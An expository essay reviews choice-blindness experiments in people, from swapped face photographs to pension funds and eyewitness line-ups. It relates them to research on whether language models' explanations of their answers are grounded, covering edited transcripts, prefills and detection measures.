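# What choice blindness experiments suggest about testing the self-explanations of language models

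## What a swapped-choice test measures, and how a language model keeps its history

Choice blindness is a person's failure to report that the outcome presented as their choice is not what they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues introduced the term in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), using an experiment on faces. The experimenter shows a participant two photographs of women, and the participant points to the one they find more attractive. A copy of the other photograph is hidden behind the one they point to. The experimenter lays the pictures face down and slides the hidden copy across the table, covering the chosen picture with a sleeve. The participant picks up the card, which shows the face they turned down a few seconds earlier, and the experimenter asks why they chose it. Most participants don't mention a swap, and many give reasons for the choice.

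When participants explain why they chose one face over another, they could draw on what caused the choice, or they could look at the card in hand and put together an account that fits it. These two sources are hard to tell apart in ordinary life, because people usually are holding the thing they chose, and the plausible reasons are often the true ones. Psychologists call a sincere explanation confabulation if it does not come from knowledge of what caused the choice. In a swap trial, the experimenter separates the two sources by presenting the rejected option as the chosen one. A control trial has the same form, but nothing is swapped.

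Language models, the programs behind chat assistants, also explain their answers readily when a user asks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge authors' ages, then told them the correct answers and asked them to explain their reasoning. Only 4 of 603 explanations attributed the error to the text or the set-up. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a readout of the process behind the judgement. That may well be right, but the wording of an explanation cannot establish it without some evidence of what produced the judgement, which the human experiments were designed to provide.

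### From group patterns to a single report

The sceptical case about human explanations goes back to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked for a reason, people work out which causes would be plausible and report those. This would explain why answers come easily and why some are right, since a good guess will find the true cause when it is conspicuous and plausible. On this view, a correct explanation is no evidence that the person looked inward.

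Their best-known example is a study of stockings. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical. People nevertheless preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by a factor of almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played any part. (The effect was an accident. Nisbett and Wilson had been trying, without success, to sway people by the smell of the garments.)

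Only the totals show that position influenced the shoppers' choices. Any given shopper who took the right-most pair might have taken it wherever it lay. The same problem is clearer in a second study from the article, in which students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later named, among other things, a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers (here "Tide") from 10% to 20% on average. About half of the students who gave a target answer would therefore have given it anyway, but the data don't show which ones. Nisbett and Wilson could only divide the total number of students who said the word pairs had influenced them by the estimated number who were influenced. Across eight target words, this ratio ranged from 0 to 244%.

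Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that shoppers may have denied the role of position to avoid looking foolish. They acknowledged that a factor can tip a choice without being its main cause, so people who named something else may have been right that it mattered more. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stockings case, makes the more basic objection that the usual reading confuses the causes of a mental process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. A shopper could then be well aware of deciding without knowing what prompted the decision. This is a serious point about what "introspection" should cover, but anyone relying on an explanation still has to worry that it gives the wrong causes.

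*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) explains why research along these lines soon stalled. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed comparing people's explanations with the guesses of observers who had only read a description of the situation. If the people who made the choice did no better than the observers, they presumably had no private source of information. In practice, too many things influence both sets of answers for the comparison to show much. Researchers also had no set of reports from ordinary people that they knew to be confabulated and could compare with normal ones. And critics found the stockings task contrived, since shoppers rarely choose between identical goods.

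A swap avoids much of this difficulty because the experimenter only needs to know which face the participant chose, not why. Suppose a participant picks the dark-haired woman, receives the blonde, and explains that he loves blondes. That reason cannot have produced his choice, and the experimenter can see this without averaging over other people. Johansson and colleagues wrote in 2005 that earlier work had found such discrepancies in group patterns "but not for each of the individuals at hand".

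A single report from a swap trial is decisive only when it names something that differs between the two options. Most reasons are less specific than a preference for blondes, and a remark about nice eyes could apply to either photograph. Even a confabulated answer on a swap trial doesn't prove that the same person's explanations are made up when nothing has been swapped. Showing that requires a further argument based on how closely the two kinds of report resemble each other.

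### Noticing, reporting and grounding

A participant in a swap trial can notice the mismatch, report it, or give an explanation based on what produced the choice. None of these guarantees the others, so a swap trial is not a single pass-or-fail test of self-knowledge.

Suppose a woman prefers a smiling face to a solemn one because of the smile, but is then handed the solemn one. She might notice the swap but, to avoid embarrassing the experimenter, not report it and invent an explanation by praising the calm expression. Alternatively, she might miss the swap and say that she liked the smile, while looking at a face that doesn't have one. Her explanation is then accurate, although she has neither noticed nor reported the swap. Or she might suspect a trick and announce a swap at every third card. If this is one of those cards, she reports a swap she hasn't noticed, and any reason she adds may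 still be a guess.

Choice blindness, as defined above, concerns only whether people report a swap, which is sometimes all one needs to know. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a swap experiment on people who compare AI-written answers to produce training data, and accepts that some participants may have noticed a swap without reporting it. This makes no difference to the company collecting the data, because those participants submit the same wrong label as the ones who noticed nothing. But someone deciding whether to trust an explanation needs to know what it is based on.

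Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls a model's description of its internal state grounded if it depends causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A description can be true without being grounded. For example, a model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model because its training included that fact, without inspecting its internal state. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* likewise requires the model to report the state because it has the state.

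An explanation of a choice is grounded if it would have been different had something else produced the choice. It is harder to show that an explanation is grounded than that it is ungrounded. One remark about blondes can establish that an explanation is ungrounded. But if the woman in the example says that she liked the smile, we would also need to know what she would have said had she picked the face for its hair, since she may praise everyone's smile. Johansson and colleagues collected remarks of this kind, which fit only the original face, and classed them as unquestionably truthful. That seems slightly generous, because such a remark shows that the participant remembers the face she chose, but not that she chose it for the smile.

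### Counting detections

Reporting is the easiest of the three to measure. The hit rate is the share of swap trials in which the participant reports a swap, and the false alarm rate is the share of control trials in which they wrongly report one. The hit rate alone can mislead, because a participant who reports a swap on every trial has a perfect hit rate without detecting anything.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of swaps reported and the share of control trials without a false alarm. Suppose a cautious participant reports 40 of 100 swaps and raises 5 false alarms in 100 control trials. Their balanced accuracy is (40% + 95%) / 2 = 67.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

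A second measure, d-prime, comes from signal detection theory, the statistical study of how well an observer tells a signal from noise:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the curve lies. For the cautious participant, z(0.40) = −0.25 and z(0.05) = −1.64, so d′ is about 1.39. A d′ of zero means the participant cannot tell swap trials from control trials.

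A more suspicious participant might have 80 hits and 45 false alarms. Balanced accuracy is again 67.5%, but d′ falls to 0.84 − (−0.13) = 0.97. The two measures differ because d′ is meant to separate how well someone discriminates from how readily they speak up. It assumes that the participant's feeling that something is wrong follows a bell curve of the same width on both kinds of trial, and that the participant speaks whenever the feeling passes some threshold. When both assumptions hold, a change in readiness to speak does not by itself change d′. Neither measure can identify a participant who notices every swap but never says so.

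In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into a model's side of a conversation and then asked the model whether any of it was foreign. On text that contradicted its preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 55 to 68% but detected only 9 to 35% of the insertions. Balanced accuracy was higher because it averages accuracy on inserted and untouched text, and the model never flagged untouched text. With a false alarm rate of exactly zero, d-prime has no finite value unless the researcher first adjusts the counts.

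Wang and colleagues also recorded whether a model's final answer returned to its usual preference. Across models, how often this happened was almost unrelated to how often the model reported the insertion (a correlation of 0.08). A model that returns to its old preference may have noticed the insertion without saying so, or it may simply be answering the question again. Either way, a count of explicit reports leaves out part of how a model responds to a changed history.

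### How a language model keeps its history

In the face experiment, the experimenter can swap the card but cannot directly alter the participant's memory of having chosen. With a chat model, whoever controls the text controls nearly all the information available to the model.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes each token from all the text before it. In a chat, this text is the transcript, which contains the user's messages and the model's replies in order, with markers showing where each turn begins and ends. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as stateless by default. The model does not retain its last answer between messages, so the developer sends the full conversation with every request.

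At each token it reads, the model computes a large set of numbers, called activations, which depend on the text so far and carry information that the words do not state. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) gives an example, mostly from Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model from Meta. A user asks the model to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. The stored activations over the user's question already contain the topic the model will write about. When Asvin G. and Lindsey overwrote them with activations from a request to describe haggis, the model wrongly judged that someone else had written the start of an answer it had freely written itself. They could induce this error in all eight subject areas they tried.

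Software often stores activations during a conversation to save time, but it can always compute them again from the text. If someone edits the transcript and the model reads it afresh, the new activations come only from the edited text. The model then has nothing equivalent to the participant's memory of pointing at the other face.

A model may still lean toward its original choice after someone has swapped its answer. If the question and the text before it are unchanged, rereading them produces the same activations, apart from small numerical differences, so a strong preference will form again. But models usually pick each token with some randomness. If the model was equally likely to pick either option, the only record of its choice was in the words that were replaced.

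The mildest way to interfere with this history is misattribution, in which the experimenter leaves the transcript unchanged but makes a false statement about it. In one of Wu's examples, DeepSeek-V3 picks response B and calls response A unhelpful and repetitive. The experimenter then says that the model preferred A and asks what makes A stronger. The model argues for A and calls B confusing. Its real choice is still in the transcript, so a model that does object may only have looked up its earlier answer, as any other reader could.

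In a replaced turn, the experimenter deletes the model's reply and writes another in its place. This needs no special access, since Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier replies themselves. A prefill is text that the experimenter supplies as the beginning of a reply, or of the reasoning before it, for the model to continue. Lindsey prefilled a reply from Claude Opus 4.1 with the single word "bread", which made no sense in context, and the model called it an accident in the following turn.

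Wang and colleagues call all of their insertions prefills, including whole earlier turns, whereas Anthropic uses the word only for text at the very end of the transcript, which the model then continues. The difference matters in practice because Anthropic's interface accepts prefills in this narrower sense only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error for later ones. Researchers can still rewrite the later models' previous turns.

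## The 2005 experiment with swapped photographs

Because experimenters can't edit a person's memory the way a developer edits a transcript, Johansson and colleagues used a card trick they developed with a professional magician. As Johansson (2006) explains in *Choice Blindness*, the experimenter in a swap trial holds two cards in each hand, with the rival face hidden behind the visible one. When the experimenter slides the hidden card across the table, the front card stays behind, its black back matching the black tabletop, until the experimenter's sleeve sweeps it into a compartment at the table's edge. The participant loses sight of the faces for about two seconds.

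The 120 participants, some of them students, believed the experiment was about choice and facial attractiveness. Each chose between the faces in 15 pairs of black-and-white photographs of women, and the experimenter swapped the photographs in the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs. Participants explained those three choices and three unswapped ones. They knew beforehand that they would have to explain some choices, but not which. Johansson and colleagues excluded two people who noticed the trick because the experimenter performed it clumsily, which left 118 participants and 354 swap trials.

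The experiment divided participants into six groups by how long they could look at each pair (two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time) and by whether the photographs in the swapped pairs were fairly similar or fairly dissimilar. Independent raters had scored the similarity of each pair from 1 to 10. The similar pairs averaged 5.7 and the dissimilar ones 3.4. The experimenter swapped one set of pairs for half of the participants and used the same set as controls for the other half, so the explanations of swapped and unswapped choices concerned the same photographs overall.

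### How many swaps people reported

Johansson and colleagues counted a swap as detected if the participant showed any sign of noticing it during the trial, including a vague remark that something had gone wrong with the choice. Participants detected 46 of the 354 swaps (13%). Even in the easiest condition, with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, they detected no more than 27%.

The experimenter then interviewed participants, asking what they had thought of the experiment, whether anything had seemed odd, and whether they had noticed anything strange about the pictures. If they still voiced no suspicion, the experimenter described a supposedly hypothetical experiment with swapped faces and asked whether they would notice such a swap. Of the participants who had missed every swap, 84% thought they would. The experimenter then revealed the trick and asked everyone whether they had noticed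 anything like it. Anyone who said yes could go through their chosen pictures and pick out the suspicious ones.

Adding these retrospective detections brought the total to at most 26% of all swap trials, or about 92. (The 26% covers all six groups, while the 27% above is the best result of a single group.) Up to half of the detections therefore came to light only in the interview, and its opening question added just one. The later questions were much more leading, and a person who has just learned about a trick may remember a passing doubt as having noticed the swap. Johansson and colleagues deliberately chose to count too many detections rather than too few, and even included participants who also picked out pictures that nobody had swapped. They gave no false alarm rate for the control trials, but this matters less than usual because lucky guesses could only have raised the number of swaps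 caught.

Johansson and colleagues also recalculated the results without any trial that came after a participant's first detection. A participant who catches the first swap might then inspect every card and catch the other two as well. She would contribute three detections, but only the first is evidence of what an unsuspecting person notices. With this correction, the overall detection rate was significantly lower, but the comparisons between groups came out the same. In an earlier experiment by the same team, with faces on a computer screen and five swaps in 30 trials, the correction lowered the detection rate from 32% to 20%. The researchers had no doubt that most people would spot the swaps immediately if told to look for them, so the low rates describe people who have no reason to check.

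Participants who could look for as long as they liked detected somewhat more swaps than those with a time limit, although those given five seconds did no better than those given two. Johansson and colleagues concluded that people should be free to decide when they are ready to choose. But participants without a limit may have detected more swaps simply because they looked for longer than five seconds. The two-second limit does not seem to have made the choices meaningless, since most people given two seconds felt they had enough time, and the time limits did not change which faces people preferred.

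The similarity of the two photographs made no difference to how often participants detected the swap, which Johansson and colleagues took as a sign that the effect is robust. But their two sets of pairs differed in similarity by only 2.3 points on a ten-point scale, so the result provides little evidence about extreme cases. Johansson grants in his thesis that it would seem impossible to swap Marilyn Monroe for Marilyn Manson without anyone noticing.

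In another preliminary experiment, 18 participants chose between men's faces while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They missed 63% of the swaps even though they looked at the pictures both when choosing and when giving their reasons, so the misses were not simply a failure to look at the second picture.

It remains unclear why participants missed the swaps. They may not have stored the first face in enough detail, they may have forgotten it within two seconds, or the new card may have overwritten the memory. They may also have remembered the first face but never compared it with the second. The difference matters for the explanations, because someone with no memory of the first face can only make up a reason from the second, while someone who remembers it but didn't compare the two could still give the real reason. In a later thesis, *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*,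 Vogel still describes the mechanisms of choice blindness as largely unknown.

### The reasons people gave

Johansson and colleagues expected participants to sound different when explaining a choice they had not made. They predicted that participants would say "I don't know" more often, give shorter answers, laugh nervously, and refer back more often to what they had thought while choosing. They also expected these explanations to show less feeling, detail and confidence. Independent raters scored the explanations on all these points except length, which the researchers computed. The raters did not know which explanations came from swap trials.

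They found almost no difference. Reports averaged 33 characters on control trials and 38 on swap trials, which was not a significant difference. Emotion, detail and certainty were also about the same. Their averages were between 3.1 and 3.5 on scales from 1 to 5, so the similarity was not just a result of participants being bored. The only significant difference was that participants questioned their own choice more often after a swap, though still in only 5% of reports.

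The raters then compared each report from a swap trial with the two photographs. Johansson and colleagues sorted the reports into eight categories, from reasons that fit only the face in the participant's hand to reasons that fit only the face they had chosen:

| Category | What puts a report there | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific confabulation | A feature that only the swapped-in face has | "I like earrings!" | 13.3% |
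| Detailed confabulation | A score above 4 out of 5 for detail | She looks like the speaker's aunt | 17.3% |
| Emotional confabulation | A score above 4 out of 5 for emotion | She looks "very hot" in the picture | 9.3% |
| Simple confabulation | A general description that could fit either face | A nicely shaped face and chin | 10.8% |
| Relational confabulation | A general comparison that could fit either face | She has "more personality" | 21.3% |
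| Uncertainty | A score below 2 out of 5 for certainty | "I don't know" | 11.6% |
| Dynamic report | Participants question their own choice | "Why did I choose her? She looks very masculine!" | 5.2% |
| Original choice | A feature that only the originally chosen face has | "Because she was smiling", about a solemn face | 11.2% |

Only the first and last categories tie a reason to one particular face, and all the raters had to agree before a report was placed in either. Together they make up 24.5% of the reports. The four middle categories with "confabulation" in their names rest on a weaker inference. Johansson and colleagues reasoned that a vivid or detailed account of a face the speaker had rejected was probably invented. That is plausible, but a vivid report could also describe the face the speaker remembers choosing.

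Of the reports that fit only one face, slightly more were about the card in hand (13.3%) than about the original choice (11.2%). The swapped card clearly shaped some answers, but the original choice still had some influence. The exact balance may not mean much, because it depends on which face in a pair happens to have earrings or a smile.

This way of sorting explanations doesn't work for ordinary choices. On a control trial, participants are holding the face they chose, so a reason can't fit the chosen face and contradict the one in hand. The raters could compare swap and control reports for tone and length, but not for whether the reasons came from the original choice.

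### A closer comparison in 2006

An answer of 33 characters is only about six words, so any difference would be hard to see. For their 2006 follow-up, Johansson and colleagues therefore asked some participants to say more. Eighty people chose between 15 pairs of faces, viewing each pair for four seconds, and explained six of their choices. For three of those six, the experimenter had swapped the photographs. In one condition, the experimenter simply asked for the reasons, as before. In the other, the experimenter encouraged participants for up to a minute by nodding, saying "yes, yes" and asking what else had mattered. The short reports averaged 20 words and the long ones 97. Participants detected 27.5% of the swaps. After removing those trials and some faulty recordings, the researchers had 228 reports from control trials and 163 from swap trials.

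They compared the two sets on about 30 measures, many of them from research on language and lying. To gauge uncertainty, they counted words such as "perhaps" and silences longer than half a second. They counted pronouns because liars tend to refer to themselves less. They also measured how varied and complex the language was, on the theory that inventing a reason takes effort and leaves less capacity for elaborate speech.

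Two measures differed, and only in the long reports. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words on control trials and 7.8% on swap trials, and positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. Both differences are in the direction one would expect if people had more to say, and more that was positive, about a face they really preferred. But with 30 tests at the usual 5% threshold, one or two should be significant by chance. Neither result is significant after a standard correction for the number of tests, and neither appeared when the researchers re-examined the 2005 reports.

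A second method, latent semantic analysis, compares meanings instead of counting words. It represents each word as a point in a many-dimensional space, where words that occur in similar contexts in a large body of text lie close together. The researchers averaged the points for the words in each report, then measured the distance between the average swap report and the average control report. The distance was no larger than one would expect from dividing the reports into two groups at random.

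Both methods found clear differences between men's and women's reports, including more than 20 on the word counts, so they can detect some differences. But a difference between the swap reports and the control reports could be much harder to find, because the same people produced both, whereas men and women are different speakers with different habits. Johansson and colleagues acknowledged that failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, but the result impressed them because they had predicted huge differences.

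### The radical reading and an early objection

In the 2005 article, Johansson and colleagues raised what they called a radical reading of their results. At least some explanations on swap trials are confabulated. If explanations of ordinary choices look the same, the same process may produce both, and confabulation may be normal even without a swap. On this reading, truthful reporting is "something that needs to be argued for".

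In a commentary in the same journal as the 2006 study, Moore and Haggard argued that the swap was too unusual to support such a broad conclusion. They said that people make other mistakes about their own actions when an experimenter makes it unclear who caused something, or when they have brain damage, but that otherwise their sense of what they are doing is fairly reliable. They cited a study in which surgeons stimulated part of patients' brains. A weak current gave patients an urge to make a particular movement, and a stronger one produced the movement. Because the urge came before the movement, the patients cannot have made it up afterwards to explain what they had done.

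Moore and Haggard also thought that the participants did not care much about the faces. A participant holding the wrong card can either accept that pointing at one face has somehow produced the other, or find new reasons for the choice, and the second is easier when little is at stake. Participants might also suspect a swap and not want to say so. Moore and Haggard thought it would be a better test to use choices about moral questions, or to tell participants that they would sometimes not get the face they chose.

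They did concede that people know less about why they act than about what they are doing, and that reasons are easier to reshape afterwards. This matters here because the question "why did you choose her?" is about reasons. A person can reliably know that they pointed at a face, but this does not make the reason they give for pointing any more reliable.

In their reply, Hall, Johansson and colleagues said that introspection about some decisions may sometimes be confabulatory, a weaker claim than their critics had attributed to them. They would have preferred to find clear differences between the two kinds of report, which would have let them tell true reasons from invented ones. They denied that the choice of faces was artificial, arguing that many people have strong opinions about looks. They also cited a new experiment with jam and tea in a supermarket, but admitted that it did not involve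 the moral decisions Moore and Haggard had asked for.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues disputed the suggestion that participants had hidden their suspicions. They noted that many of the nearly 500 people they had tested by then were astonished to learn of the swaps. They also pointed to the 84% who were sure they would notice a swap, an odd claim from someone who had just noticed one and kept quiet. This is good evidence against widespread deliberate concealment, but weaker evidence against a vague unease that participants never put into words. Testing for that unease requires a measure that does not depend on what participants say.

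Johansson's thesis gives another reason to doubt that participants were merely being polite. When people in the 2006 study saw the same pairs again, they were much more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected if the photographs had been swapped the first time. Politeness alone would not explain this, but praising a face aloud might make people like it more even if they had noticed the swap.

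Moore later worked with Hall and Johansson on the reverse of the original trick. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) report that people who reached the face they wanted through the wrong action rejected it with very high confidence. A person's sense of what they did can therefore mislead them about whether they got what they chose, so it is a less dependable guide than Moore and Haggard implied in their commentary.

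Hall, Johansson and colleagues said the radical reading remained a hypothesis for further experiments. The similar reports don't show whether it is correct, because a remembered reason and a guessed one can sound the same. To tell them apart, experimenters need to study choices whose causes they know in advance.

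## Swapped choices in taste, money, morals and politics

Moore and Haggard objected, among other things, that people have little at stake when they choose between strangers' faces. Experimenters have since swapped jams, moral opinions, pension funds, crime suspects and school chairs. People miss swaps of all these kinds, but the share they detect varies greatly, partly because some choices are easier to remember and partly because researchers count detections differently.

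For *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues ran a tasting stand in a supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, picked one, and then sampled what they thought was the same one again while explaining their choice. Each container had a lid at both ends and a divider inside, so the experimenter could turn it over and serve the other product. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

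The same group tested moral opinions in *Lifting the veil of morality* (2012). Participants rated their agreement with moral statements on a paper questionnaire. When they turned the page, a strip containing some of the statements came off on the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. Their original ratings now expressed the opposite view. Of 160 participants, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the view they had just rejected. The group's *How the polls can be both spot on and dead wrong* (2013) used a similar trick during a Swedish election campaign. The experimenters altered enough answers to move each participant into the opposing political camp, and participants detected at most 22% of the changes.

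*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) adapted the Swedish study for Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Magicians posing as political researchers interviewed 56 people in Buenos Aires, and more than 3,000 others completed a version online. The online participants saw four of their answers again, said how confident they were in each and could change any of them. For most participants, the researchers had moved two of the four answers to the other side of the scale.

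A missed swap could do harm in finance and criminal justice. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, asked people to divide a hypothetical pension contribution among three to six funds, then replaced one of the funds before showing them their portfolio. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *'This Is the Person You Selected'*, showed people films of minor crimes and asked them to pick out those involved from photo line-ups. The computer then sometimes presented a different person as their selection. The paper cites a real case in which a witness said "I think it's number six", an official wrote down number seven, and neither the witness nor the solicitor objected when the official read it back. The solicitor found the error two years later.

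Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014) used the method in schools for *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Adolescents chose between classroom furnishings on a computer, and younger children chose between toys that an experimenter hid in a box and could swap. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) repeated the face experiment with participants in Singapore for *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) repeated it with students in China for *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*. More recently, Wu tested people who compare AI-written answers, and *Choice Blindness in a Military Setting* (*Human Factors*, 2026) extended the research to the military.

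| Study | Choice | People | Swaps per person | What the rate counts | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues (2010) | Jam and tea | 180 | 1 | Swaps reported at the time or afterwards | At most a third |
| Hall and colleagues (2012) | Moral opinions | 160 | 2 | People who caught both reversals | 31% |
| Hall and colleagues (2013) | Political opinions, Sweden | 162 | Several | Altered answers noticed | At most 22% |
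| McLaughlin and Somerville | Pension funds | 98 | 1 or 2 | Swaps reported at the time or afterwards | 28.5–37.2% |
| Sagana and colleagues, immediate test | Line-ups | 57 | 2 or 4 | Mostly people who noticed any swap | 65–68% at the time, 94–100% by the end |
| Sagana and colleagues, after 48 hours | Line-ups | 52 | 2 | Swaps | 31.7% at the time, 60.6% by the end |
| Sauerland and colleagues, ages 11–16 | Classroom chairs | 87 | 1 | Swaps | About 10% at the time, 55–58% by the end |
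| Sauerland and colleagues, ages 7–10 | Toys | 117 | 2 | Swaps reported at the time | 51–57% |
| Taya and colleagues | Faces | 32 | 5 | Swaps reported at the time | 16.9% |
| Wang, Zhao and colleagues | Sad and neutral faces | 60 | 6 | Swaps reported at the time or afterwards | 17.8% sad, 34.4% neutral |
| Rieznik and colleagues, street | Political opinions, Argentina | 56 | 2.3 on average | Altered answers noticed in the interview | 40% |
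| Rieznik and colleagues, online | Political opinions, Argentina | 2,472 | 2 | Altered answers people asked to change | 45% |
| Vogel and colleagues | Faces | 80 | 2 | Swaps rejected by pressing a button | 23% |

### Why the rates cannot simply be averaged

The last column mixes several kinds of percentage. In the 48-hour eyewitness experiment, the 52 participants reported 31.7% of the swaps at the time, or 60.6% including those they reported in a final questionnaire, and 81% of the participants caught at least one swap. Similarly, witnesses in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (2018) detected 18.9% of swaps at the time and 60.9% at some point.

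Researchers also ask different questions afterwards. Taya and colleagues told participants that there had been two groups and that only one had seen swapped faces. When asked which group they had been in, 81% chose the one with swaps. But everyone had been in that group, so the result doesn't show how many were guessing. Taya and colleagues therefore based their analysis on what participants had reported at the time, when nobody raised a false alarm.

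Each swap gives participants another chance to become suspicious, so McLaughlin and Somerville ended the session as soon as someone detected one. Of 98 participants, 24 caught the first swap, and 25 of the remaining 74 caught the second, for a total of 49 detections in 172 swaps, or 28.5%. The higher figure of 37.2% comes from assuming that the 24 people who stopped early would also have caught the second swap, which involved a less similar fund. That assumption may be too generous, since 7 of the 12 people who detected a swap in the Singapore experiment missed a later one.

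The experiments also differ in whether people can correct an answer without accusing anyone of tampering with it. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017), only 8 of 54 participants were counted as detecting the manipulation. Yet participants corrected 61% of their altered answers, often saying that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. The Argentine interviewers heard similar excuses, and nobody they interviewed suspected a trick. Most of these people would be classed as choice-blind if only accusations counted as detection, but their corrections suggest that they usually noticed something wrong.

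People who are given the chance to correct an answer may also use it to change their minds. In the Argentine online study, participants changed about 7% of the unaltered answers. If these count as false alarms, the balanced accuracy is (45% + 93%) / 2 = 69%. That is well above chance, but some of the corrections to altered answers were probably changes of mind too.

There appears to be no meta-analysis of choice blindness, and simply pooling these percentages would produce a figure with little meaning. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues argue in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) that the size of the effect depends strongly on design details. Comparisons within a single experiment are more informative because the scoring stays the same. The lack of a polite way to object does not fully explain the effect. In the 2024 experiment by Vogel and colleagues, participants could press a button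 on every trial to say they preferred the other face, yet they accepted 77% of ordinary swaps. Vogel also reports that people still miss swaps when told to look for them, contrary to what Johansson and colleagues expected in 2005.

### Explanations that still fit the original choice

The pension study provides some of the best evidence that people can miss a swap and still explain their original choice. Three independent raters classified 115 explanations from trials where participants missed the swap. They judged that 62% described the fund the participant had originally chosen, 20% contained details that contradicted that choice, and 18% were generic, incoherent or missing.

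One participant, shown Futura Biotech in place of the fund they had chosen, said they had picked it because it was based on European government bonds. That reason fit the bond fund they had actually chosen. Another participant had chosen a fund of American and European bonds but, after the swap, explained the choice by praising the economic boom in Asia. Neither reported a swap, but only the second gave an explanation shaped by the replacement fund.

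In the 2005 face experiment, only 11% of reports clearly referred to the original choice. Some of the difference from the pension study is due to scoring, because McLaughlin and Somerville told their raters to be cautious about calling an ambiguous remark a confabulation. Participants had also spent almost five minutes on each portfolio, and most of it was unchanged when it came back, so they may have recited their plan without reading the screen closely. Still, the share of pension swaps that went undetected, 63% to 72%, is a very poor estimate of the share of explanations that were confabulated.

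These explanations are not necessarily grounded, since people may simply have remembered what they chose. But the result does show that when people fail to report a swap, their original choice may still influence their explanation.

### What makes a swap easier to catch

Results conflict on whether the similarity of the options affects how often people notice a swap, though one would expect it to. The supermarket study found an effect for some products, and Sagana's group found one in a field study of eyewitnesses. The 2005 experiment found none, possibly because its similar and dissimilar pairs did not differ enough in similarity. The difference was larger in the school study, where adults rated the similar chairs 8.1 out of 10 for similarity and the dissimilar ones 4.1. Similarity again made no significant difference, but so few adolescents spoke up at the time that the experiment could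 easily have missed an effect.

In the pension study, detection rose from 24.5% for a similar replacement to 33.8% for a dissimilar one. But the similar replacement always came first, and the people who caught it never saw the dissimilar one. The increase could reflect growing suspicion. It could also understate the effect of dissimilarity, because the better detectors had already left.

Strength of attitude seems to matter more. In the Argentine online study, people corrected about 25% of altered answers when they had agreed or disagreed only weakly, and the rate was more than 40 percentage points higher for strong opinions. Each side was better at catching changes to its views on the issues it cared about most, which were welfare and the economy for government supporters and corruption for opposition supporters.

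The design exaggerates this effect, though. The website moved every altered answer to either 40 or 60 on a 100-point scale, so strong opinions were changed more, and more visibly, than weak ones. An answer of 95 moved 55 points to 40, while an answer of 55 moved only 15. Separating the effect of an opinion's strength from the effect of the size of the change would require moving weak and strong answers by the same distance.

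Confidence appeared to have the largest effect in the same study. People corrected about 85% of altered answers in which they had little confidence and about 5% of those in which they had a lot. But they rated their confidence after the swap, so the rating partly reflected whether the displayed answer looked wrong to them. Even when people left an altered answer alone, their confidence in it averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for unaltered answers at a similar point on the scale. They may have registered the change without objecting, or just found the new position less convincing.

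Taya and colleagues asked about certainty before the swap, which avoids this problem. Certainty predicted detection only among people who had caught an earlier swap, and that analysis covered just 30 trials.

**Personal relevance** has made little difference to how often people notice a swap. Sauerland and colleagues told some adolescents that their headmaster would use their preferences when buying furniture for the school. About 11% of them reported the swapped chair at the time, compared with 10% of those who chose between the same chairs with no link to their school. Most of the results for children also showed no clear difference in detection between choosing the toy they liked better and answering a factual question, such as which animal was faster. As a thank-you present at the end, each child received the eraser they had turned down, and about half pointed this out.

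The adolescents may not have believed that the new chairs would arrive soon enough to matter to them. Sauerland and colleagues acknowledge that relevance might help only when it is much higher, so their result does not fully answer Moore and Haggard. The moral and political studies show that people can miss swaps on serious subjects, but these studies do not compare serious choices with trivial ones under otherwise equal conditions.

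People usually catch **later swaps** more often than earlier ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014), participants detected 35%, 40% and 47% of three successive changes to their ratings of how sympathetic they found someone. The witnesses tested after 48 hours caught 23% of first swaps and 40% of second ones. But in one of the immediate eyewitness tests, with 20 people from outside universities, detection at the time fell from 80% to 50%, so catching one swap doesn't reliably make people more alert to the next.

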